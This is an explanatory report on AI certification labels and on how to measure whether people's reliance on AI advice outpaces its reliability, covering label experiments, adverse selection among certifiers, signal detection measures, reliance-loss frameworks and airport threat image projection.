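Most experiments on AI labels describe an imaginary system and ask people how much they would trust it. The early results were mixed. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults, who each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation. Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, then read about the Digital Trust Label and rated both again as if the systems had received it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

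No group in that survey rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers expected. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that trust seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification of the system, but they found seals that stood for verification the hardest to understand.

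*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in three experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to evaluate applications. Half saw a certification label with a short explanation. The label raised trust in the system's competence and intention to use it by about one point each on a seven-point scale.

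The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group. Both labels raised intention to use MyJob by more than two points compared with no label. The label with the principles raised trust more than the plain label, although it contained no test results.

In the third experiment, 846 people from a panel chosen to resemble the British population each rated two systems. One group saw the detailed label on one system, and the other group saw no labels. Everyone read that some AI systems have certificates and that any system shown without a certificate had not received one.

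| Average rating out of 7 | Group that saw one label | Group that saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the system that had a label in one group | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Intention to use that system | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Competence of the system without a label in either group | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use that system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

A label on one system made the other look worse, by about 0.3 points on each measure. The label worked about as well for music and television recommendations as for job and university applications. In the Swiss survey, by contrast, the label had a larger effect when the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat the label as a symbol of credibility and assume that the certifier has already accounted for the risks.

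The paper concludes that certification labels are an effective way to communicate trustworthiness. The three experiments show, fairly convincingly, that a label persuades people to trust a system, but they don't show that it communicates trustworthiness, because none of the systems existed and nobody saw any output. MyJob had no error rate, so the label could be neither right nor wrong about it, and the ratings would have risen just as far if the description had been of a real but useless system. To test whether labels communicate trustworthiness, researchers would have to give them to some real systems and refuse them to others based on measured performance, then check whether people's trust followed the measurements.

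### A certified system that people could use

Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer later tested certificates on a system that people could try for themselves. *Newsletter 2026_02* (2026) from RC Trust, the German research centre where the project was based, reports that certification and the system's actual quality jointly influenced people's judgments. OwnYourAI, a company that sells advice on AI, gives further results in its summary, *Certified But Imperfect*.

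The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those who thought the system was certified trusted it more than the others (3.53 compared with 3.19) and expected to be slightly less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). After they had used it, its reliability was the strongest influence on both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had any direct effect on either. The certificate still affected trust indirectly, because people who found a certified system unreliable felt more let down than those who found an uncertified system unreliable, and this lowered their trust.

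That is reassuring where people use a system often and can see its mistakes. A job applicant assessed by a system like MyJob would never get that experience, and doctors may wait weeks to learn whether a reading was right. For users like these, a certificate's first impression could last a long time.

The certificate also affected reliance. When the system was unreliable, people who thought it was certified followed its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, and it does mean less underreliance. But it would show that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice only if they did not also follow wrong advice more often, and OwnYourAI gives no figure for that.

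Suppose that a badge leads the hospital's doctors to accept 88% of the X-ray tool's right outputs instead of 80%, and 52% of its wrong ones instead of 40%. If *q* is the tool's accuracy and each X-ray calls for a yes or a no, the share of right decisions changes by

0.08*q* − 0.12(1 − *q*)

This is zero when *q* is 60%. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the badge would lead doctors to make the right decision on 840 of 1,000 X-rays instead of 780. If the tool is right only half the time, the number of right decisions would fall from 700 to 680. The badge changes the doctors' behaviour in the same way in both cases, so the value of this kind of certificate depends on which tools the certifier approves.

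### Which companies apply

A user can learn something from a certificate only if reliable systems are more likely to have one than unreliable systems. Let *r* be the share of systems on the market that are reliable, *c*1 the share of reliable systems with a certificate and *c*0 the share of unreliable systems with one. The chance that a certified system is reliable is then

*rc*1 / [*rc*1 + (1 − *r*)*c*0]

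The table shows three possibilities for a market in which 70% of systems are reliable.

| Reliable systems with a certificate | Unreliable systems with a certificate | Chance that a certified system is reliable | Chance that an uncertified system is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 88% | 54% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 80% |

In the first row, participants in the experiment by de Almeida and colleagues would have been right to think less of the system without a label. In the second row, they would have penalised it without good reason. Perhaps its maker was a small company that could not afford the fee, or was still waiting for an auditor. In the third row, they should have thought better of the unlabelled system than of the labelled one.

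The third row is possible because companies choose whether to apply. A well-known firm with satisfied customers gains little from a badge, while a firm that customers have reason to doubt may gain a lot. If the test is easy enough for both to pass and costs them the same, the second firm has more reason to pay for it, an effect economists call adverse selection.

In his 2009 paper *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Harvard Business School economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of website privacy, with other sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

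In TRUSTe's defence, the two organisations were judging different things. A company could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still bundle unwanted software with its downloads. But a visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe would still have been misled, and a "Certified AI" badge could cause the same confusion. About 95% of the certified sites had no such problem, so the seal alone was not a good reason to avoid a site. Edelman found that BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value, which suggests that the problem was lax standards rather than seals in general.

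TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checking it advertised. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over charges that the company had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites between 2006 and 2013, while telling consumers that it reviewed every site each year. The Commission also charged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, let clients keep describing it as a non-profit. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees thought it important that auditors have no financial ties to the companies they assess.

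AI developers have similar temptations. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers in a race may be inclined to misrepresent how well their systems perform or overstate their commitment to responsible AI. Companies often limit outsiders' access to their systems, commonly citing trade secrets, privacy and security. A certifier who cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's documents, which may be excellent even if the model is poor.

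### Labels that show accuracy

A label can also give a measurement that users can compare across systems. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Economists call goods "lemons" when they have faults the buyer can't see, such as a bad used car. If buyers can't tell good products from bad, they won't pay extra for the good ones, and sellers of good products may then leave the market.

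The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a mark on the skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned money for each right answer and learned after every decision whether it was right.

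Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score from external testing, either about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had poor training data and did not work as well outside the test. A last group also saw a data quality rating, which identified the bad systems exactly.

In this design, the chance of getting a right answer from an AI depended on how many of the ten systems were bad.

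| Bad systems out of ten | System chosen at random | System chosen from those with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six bad systems, using AI without the score was worse than answering alone, but using a system with a high score was better. With nine, even using a system with a high score was worse than answering alone. The value of the same label therefore depended heavily on the rest of the market, which a buyer can't see from one product's certificate.

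People who saw only names used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when most were, and they learned only a little from 30 rounds of feedback. People who saw accuracy scores often avoided bad systems and made better decisions, at least when three or six of the ten were bad. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When nine were bad, people were also worse at using the scores.

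The scores changed which AI people chose, but not how often they handed decisions to one. An assurance program that judged the labels by adoption would have found no effect, even though the labels had achieved the result such programs should aim for.

Even complete information did not lead people to use the good systems fully, so a better certificate will not remove every cause of underreliance. The 30 people who saw both accuracy and data quality should have found nearly all their choices easy, and most of them avoided the bad systems. Yet the group handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems they could see were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one reason. Some people may also prefer to decide for themselves, as many doctors in the kidney trial seem to have done.

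In the experiment, people chose a system before seeing any output, so their choice was closer to a hospital's purchase of an X-ray tool than to a doctor's decision about one reading. The labels were also always true, but real vendors can report only the benchmark on which their product looks best. Erlei and colleagues therefore favour disclosure rules that suppliers cannot game. They think simple rules that an authority enforces may do more good than long, detailed reports.

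### What ties a certificate to reliability

A useful certificate for the X-ray tool would name the task, the kinds of image and the error rate for each kind. If the tool passed only on images from the fixed machine, the certificate would cover only those images. The software could then show the certificate only beside readings of those images.

The certificate would also name the version of the model. The Swiss Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. A vendor that updated its model every month would release 36 versions over the same period, and most would reach users without an audit. The certificate could lapse at each update until the new version passes the test. Retesting need not cost much, since software can process a few thousand stored images quickly, but the certifier has to keep the images secret so that the vendor can't adjust the model to pass. A model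 that never changes still needs an expiry date on its certificate, because the hospital may buy new machines or begin to see different patients.

Independence is harder to arrange when vendors choose and pay their own certifiers, since a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. A buyer or regulator could choose the certifier instead. *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, describes how governments could create demand by making certification compulsory for high-risk AI and by preferring certified systems in their own purchases. Compulsory certification would also partly solve the adverse selection problem, because dubious firms would no longer be the most eager to apply. But if the test were easy, every system would have a certificate and users would learn nothing from it, as in the second row of the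 table of certified and uncertified systems.

Penalties give the firms that would fail a strict test a reason to stay away. If a certificate is worth *G* to a vendor, the vendor stands to lose *L* if caught with a system that doesn't meet the standard, and the chance of being caught is *p*, then cheating pays whenever

*G* > *pL*

The same applies to certifiers. TRUSTe's $200,000 settlement came to less than $200 for each review it had allegedly skipped, and a thorough review could easily have cost more than that.

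The chance of being caught depends largely on checks made after the sale. Suppose the tool's certificate gives an error rate of 4% on images from the fixed machine. Each month the hospital could choose 200 of these images at random and compare the tool's readings with the patients' confirmed diagnoses. At the certified rate, it should find about eight errors, and it would find 16 or more by chance less than once in 100 months. A count that high would give the certifier good reason to investigate and, if necessary, suspend the certificate. A certifier that collected counts from many hospitals would notice a change sooner, and could publish the counts so that buyers did not have to rely on the original test.

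Even accurate field data on the tool would not show how doctors use it. RC Trust describes a related project by Sarah Gaballah and three colleagues on what experts and lay people expect from AI certificates. According to OwnYourAI, both groups wanted testing in real conditions and frequent verification for high-risk AI. The experts added that for systems that support medical decisions, certifiers should assess how well the person and the AI perform together. Before the redesign, such a certificate for the hospital's tool would have shown that the tool was wrong on 10% of images and that doctors accepted 40% of those errors.

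## Which measures show reliance rising faster than reliability?

Assurance programs rarely publish the share of a system's errors that users accept. They more often report trust ratings, user satisfaction, adoption, overall acceptance of the system's output, completed training courses or certificates issued, all of which can rise while decisions get worse.

In a hypothetical clinic, users change as Case B described. Their AI system is right on 80% of cases. Over a year, the share of its right outputs that they accept rises from 95% to 97%, and the share of its wrong outputs that they accept rises from 40% to 60%. The joint accuracy of users and AI falls from 86.2% to 84.2%, but the clinic's annual report could still contain only good news.

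### Program measures that can rise while results worsen

Trust ratings can change before anyone has used the system. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. A better label raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth.

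Satisfaction can rise because a company removes a step that catches errors. If the clinic dropped a step that made people stop and think, like those Buçinca and colleagues tested, its users would save time and would probably rate the system higher.

Adoption can grow because people start using a system in settings where it works badly. If the hospital extended its X-ray tool from the fixed machine to portable ones, adoption would rise from 80% to 100% of images, and the error rate of the outputs doctors see would rise from 4% to 10%.

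Overall acceptance at least measures behaviour, but it counts right and wrong outputs together. Users in Case A after the change and users in Case B before it both accept 84% of outputs. The Case A users make the right decision 82.8% of the time and the Case B users 86.2%, because the Case B users accept more right outputs and fewer wrong ones.

Training completions and certificates record events that happen before users make any decisions. All the Estonian students who read the lesson on ChatGPT would count as trained, though they were no better than the control group at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A certifier can issue more certificates by setting an easier test.

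### How trust and reliance get confused

Researchers have sometimes measured reliance and called it trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, illustrates this by citing two experiments on whether explanations increase trust. Lai and Tan found that they did, but defined trust as the share of the AI's predictions that people followed. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey and found no effect. The results are compatible, since people may follow more advice without feeling more trust.

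Teams that confuse trust with reliance may use survey results alone to predict whether people will rely on a system, or take behavioural data alone as evidence that people trust it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment that measured both. In it, 380 people estimated the rent for several apartments, saw a price recommended by an AI, and then set a final price. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the recommendation:

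weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first price toward the AI's recommendation. On average, people moved 69% of the way. When the AI recommended a lower price, one type of explanation increased this by about 4 percentage points. Trust ratings did not differ detectably between the groups, so a trust survey alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. The effect was small, however, and did not appear when the AI recommended a higher price. Weight of advice also does not show whether the final price was better than the first.

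In an experiment reported by Sun, people who said they relied more on an AI tended to follow its recommendations more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, found several studies in which ratings and behaviour diverged. According to the survey, a single question about trust is usually less reliable than a set of questions.

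Even a long questionnaire may measure trust poorly. Scharowski found that researchers mostly borrowed their questionnaires from work on other kinds of technology, and often changed the wording without checking that the new version still worked. The thesis reports a test of two common questionnaires with 1,485 people, who watched videos of self-driving cars or chatbots. The average trust rating on one questionnaire was 4.53 for a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and 1.78 for one that made mistakes, such as saying that a mouse is bigger than an elephant. Trust ratings can therefore detect obvious unreliability, but the clinic's users have stopped noticing errors, so their ratings will not reveal them.

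### Measures that can detect the gap

To find out whether reliance has risen faster than reliability, the clinic needs four figures from before and after the change: the system's accuracy in use, how often people accept its advice when it is right, how often they accept it when it is wrong, and the accuracy of people and the system together (joint accuracy). Comparing joint accuracy with the accuracy of people alone and the system alone shows whether the combination does better than either.

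That comparison isn't enough on its own. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose that people rely on an AI appropriately when they do better with it than either they or the AI would do alone. In Case B, people alone are right 72% of the time and the system 80%. The users beat both figures before and after the change, so by this standard their reliance was appropriate throughout, even though the change led to 20 fewer right decisions in every 1,000.

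Joint accuracy can also rise while users get worse at catching errors. Suppose the vendor improves the system's accuracy from 80% to 85% in the same year, and users' own accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Joint accuracy then rises from 86.2% to 88.0%, even though users now accept 60% of wrong outputs instead of 40%. If their acceptance rates had not changed, joint accuracy would have reached 89.3%. If the clinic doesn't measure the system's accuracy in use, it could credit its staff with an improvement that came entirely from the vendor.

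According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Some researchers measure this as the percentage of outputs a person correctly accepts or rejects. But someone who accepts every output from a system that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without checking anything.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two parts need separate figures. In its experiment, explanations raised the combined percentage by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers separated right advice from wrong, they found no sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The explanations seem to have made people follow both right and wrong advice somewhat more often.

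Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments to see what researchers measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Thirteen experiments reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so many of the experiments could have missed a design that made people too cautious. The field probably measures reliance less well than these counts suggest, because the review left out experiments that had no measure of appropriate reliance.

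### What a first answer adds

Wrong-advice acceptance includes cases where people would have made the same mistake without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then calculating two ratios.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user keeps the first answer.

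Suppose one person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answers that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is 60% (12 out of 20), and relative self-reliance is 75% (9 out of 12). The person answered 72 questions correctly at first and 81 after seeing the advice.

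The ordinary acceptance rates look quite different, at 90% for right outputs (72 of 80) and 55% for wrong ones (11 of 20). But only three of the 11 wrong outputs changed the person's answer from right to wrong. In the other eight cases, the person had already made the same mistake.

On the 68 questions where the person's first answer matched the advice, the record would look the same whether they had studied the advice, followed it blindly or never read it. Someone who ignored the AI would still appear to accept 75% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, but the two ratios would correctly show that this person never switched.

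Raees and Papangelis describe three approaches that classify the eight questions both the person and the AI got wrong differently. The traditional approach counts them as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave them out. A third approach, based on whether technology has a good or bad influence on decisions, labels them harmful reliance. Studies that report "overreliance" may therefore be counting different things. A hospital can't ignore these cases, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether the person or the AI made it first.

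Each ratio can mislead if reported alone. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
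| Average trust out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The paper takes the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the group without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their own answers and showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. In a yes-or-no task, people show some discrimination only if the rate of switching to right advice and the rate of rejecting wrong advice add up to more than 100%. The sum was 101% without explanations and 108% with them, so explanations may have helped a little, though the increase in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant. Trust ratings hardly differed between the groups.

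In other experiments, one ratio improved while the other got worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanations. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, where 126 people classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores had the opposite effect, helping people keep their correct answers but making them less likely to adopt correct advice. A researcher could make either design look good or bad by reporting only one ratio.

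### How asking for a first answer changes behaviour

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the tool's can itself reduce overreliance, and Buçinca and colleagues used it for that purpose. If the hospital asks doctors for a first reading during a test but shows the tool's output immediately in normal work, the test will probably understate how many of the tool's errors they accept in normal work. The test may also exaggerate underreliance, since people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have given.

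The effect of answering before seeing the AI's prediction may depend on the task. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reports that they found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the prediction at once. Still, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer, so much of the evidence comes from a way of working that many organisations don't use.

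People's first answers can also stop being independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose invented patients with help from an AI, and noticed that repeated use could influence even the answers people gave before seeing its advice on a new patient. If people have learned an AI's mistakes, they will agree with it from the start, and the two ratios will leave those cases out.

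An organisation can avoid both problems by comparing staff who see the advice with similar staff who don't. The Spanish consultation trial did this by hiding the assistant's suggestions in some consultations. The trial showed how much the advice changed answers on average, but not which doctors or cases it affected.

### Separating readiness to accept from discrimination

When users accept more wrong outputs, they may have become more willing to accept any output, or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish a signal from background noise, measures these two changes separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Berger and colleagues used it to study how people take AI advice.

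The theory supposes that each output gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The user accepts any output whose impression passes a threshold. If *H* is right-advice acceptance, *F* is wrong-advice acceptance, and *z* converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve, then

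*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Discrimination, *d*′, is the distance between users' average impressions of right and wrong outputs. It is zero when users accept both equally often. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. Users lean towards acceptance when *c* is negative and towards rejection when it is positive.

Before the change in Case B, *z*(0.95) is 1.64 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, so *d*′ is 1.90 and *c* is −0.70. The table gives the results for both cases.

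| | Right-advice acceptance | Wrong-advice acceptance | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, before | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Case A, after | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Case B, before | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Case B, after | 97% | 60% | 1.63 | −1.07 |

In Case B, users became more willing to accept outputs and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones (discrimination). If their discrimination had stayed at 1.90, accepting 97% of right outputs would have meant accepting about 49% of wrong ones. Greater willingness therefore explains roughly 9 points of the 20-point rise in acceptance of wrong outputs, and poorer discrimination explains the other 11. A warning that made users more cautious would address only the greater willingness.

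In Case A, *d*′ rises although the gap between the two acceptance rates is 30 points both before and after the change. The apparent improvement depends on assuming that impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. The measure is also sensitive to small changes when acceptance is close to 100%. If users in Case B accepted 99% of right outputs after the change instead of 97%, a difference of two decisions in 100, *d*′ would be 2.07, higher than before the change.

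Cases where the person initially agreed with the AI also distort *d*′. The person who ignored the AI completely would get a *d*′ of 0.93, which reflects their knowledge of the subject rather than any judgment of the advice. When first answers are available, it is better to calculate *d*′ only from cases of initial disagreement, as Berger and colleagues did.

Pooled across the ten datasets, people switched to the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and strongly tended to reject it. The corresponding rates for the tiebreakers in the alternative procedure were 71% and 53%, which give a *d*′ of about 0.48 and a *c* of about −0.31. The tiebreakers were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests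 that the procedure did better mainly because it adopted more of the AI's answers. This may not hold for every dataset, because the ten differed considerably.

Berger and colleagues show that a negative criterion, which leans towards acceptance, helps when the AI is more accurate than people. A neutral criterion is best when the two are about equally accurate.

Signal detection can also measure how people judge the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. People who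 explored the evidence kept about the same threshold as those who worked alone.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because accuracy figures don't show it. In a criminal investigation, for example, it could mean more false accusations and fewer missed suspects. But people without AI set a very strict threshold (*c* = 1.16), so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistakes are worse.

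### How much each kind of mistake costs

*d*′ and *c* describe how users behave but not how many correct decisions they lose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, calculates this loss by comparing people with a hypothetical decision-maker who uses the same information as well as possible. It measures reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer.

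Suppose a doctor and the X-ray tool disagree on 100 images. The tool is right on 56 of the 70 from the fixed machine and 6 of the 30 from portable ones. Always following the tool gives 62 right decisions, while always following the doctor gives 38. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the tool is right on each kind of image, so they follow the tool on all the fixed-machine images and the doctor on all the portable ones. They make 80 right decisions and rely on the tool in 70% of cases.

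Now suppose the doctor follows the tool on 60 of the fixed-machine images and 20 of the portable ones, chosen at random within each kind. Reliance is 80%, and the doctor makes about 62 right decisions, 18 fewer than the ideal. The framework splits this loss into two parts.

- An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool on 80 images would choose all 70 from the fixed machine and 10 from portable ones, and would be right on 74. The 6 decisions lost compared with 80 are the **reliance loss**, which comes from following the tool too often.
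- The doctor also follows the tool on 80 images but is right on only 62. The other 12 lost decisions are the **discrimination loss**, which comes from following it on the wrong images.

Correcting only the amount of reliance could make decisions worse. If a warning made the doctor an eighth less likely to follow the tool on every kind of image, reliance would fall to the ideal 70%, but right decisions would fall from 62 to about 59. Telling the doctor which machine took each image could help much more.

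Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this overreliance was why explanations had not helped. But following the AI too often accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in it would not have helped much.

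The framework can also show that an experiment left little room for people to improve on the AI. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also having the people's answers. People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw heatmap explanations, but a smaller discrimination loss.

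These estimates depend on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. If every case is different, an ideal decision-maker based on the recorded results effectively knows the answers in advance. No one could meet that standard, so people's discrimination looks worse than it is. Guo and colleagues tested their conclusions against a lower standard by grouping similar cases, and the conclusions held.

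### What each measure can and cannot detect

| Measure | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Users' attitude, and errors obvious enough to change it | They rise with a label or a new design, even if the system is no better |
| Satisfaction | Whether people find the system pleasant and convenient | It can rise when a useful check disappears |
| Adoption | Whether the system reaches users | It can rise because people use the system on unsuitable cases |
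| Overall acceptance | How often people follow the system | It combines right and wrong outputs |
| Training completions | Who has taken a course | They don't show whether anyone catches more errors |
| Certificates issued | How many systems or people have met a standard | They rise when the standard falls |
| System accuracy in use | Changes in reliability | It doesn't show what users do with the output |
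| Right-advice acceptance | Underreliance | It is highest when people accept everything |
| Wrong-advice acceptance | Overreliance | It is lowest when people reject everything, and it includes mistakes they would have made anyway |
| Joint accuracy | The overall result, if all mistakes cost the same | A better system can hide worse checking by users |
| Relative AI reliance | Whether right advice corrects users' mistakes | It rises if users switch more often regardless of quality |
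| Relative self-reliance | Whether users keep right answers despite wrong advice | It rises if users never switch, and asking for a first answer may change behaviour |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | How well users separate right outputs from wrong ones | It is unstable when acceptance is near 0% or 100%, and initial agreement can inflate it |
| Criterion (*c*) | Readiness to accept | The best value depends on how accurate the system and its users are |
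| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | How many right decisions each problem costs | They depend on an estimate of the best result anyone could achieve |

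## How could a program run these measurements?

To find out whether a new feature leads users to accept more wrong outputs, a program has to know which outputs were wrong and how often users would have accepted them without the feature. A five-step experiment can provide both.

1. Choose the task, the cases and the source of truth, and write them down before collecting any data. The hospital's task could be to decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the truth could be the diagnosis that two specialists reach after seeing the patient's later tests. A fifth of the images should come from portable machines, as in ordinary use.
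2. Test the tool without doctors, and the doctors without the tool.
3. Give the feature to a random half of the doctors and change nothing for the rest. It is better to divide doctors than X-rays, because doctors who switch between two screens may carry habits from one to the other.
4. Separate the right outputs from the wrong ones, and compare how often each group of doctors accepted each kind.
5. Repeat the experiment when the vendor updates the model or the hospital starts to use it on different patients.

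The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends similar checks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). These include testing staff without the system, measuring how many errors staff detect, and reviewing human oversight after each update, since a change in the system can make earlier training obsolete. It is less clear how often a program should monitor an unchanged system. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists this as an open question.

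A hospital that skips the third and fourth steps may be unable to interpret its own records. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans as an American health system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers say this drop is consistent with radiologists learning that the flags were usually right, but also with radiologists no longer checking them.

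### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have long tested their staff with planted errors. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the technique.

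Its purpose is partly to keep screeners alert, because real bombs are extremely rare and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Users of an AI tool that is seldom wrong are likewise more likely to miss its errors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests, but screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. A score on planted errors can therefore show who is doing better, or whether a group has improved, but it may exaggerate how many natural errors people catch.

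Reliable scores also require a lot of data. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, and reaching that took 214 planted threats per screener on average. It took more in later years, when most screeners scored so high that their scores hardly differed. They may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the images.

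The airport's scores covered only hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. An AI assurance program that plants wrong outputs must therefore also record how often users reject correct ones.

EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) suggests using threat image projection to keep the people who oversee automated decisions attentive. The airport evidence supports this only indirectly, because the screeners there searched images without automated explosive detection. The study therefore measured how well they found threats, not how they responded to automated advice.

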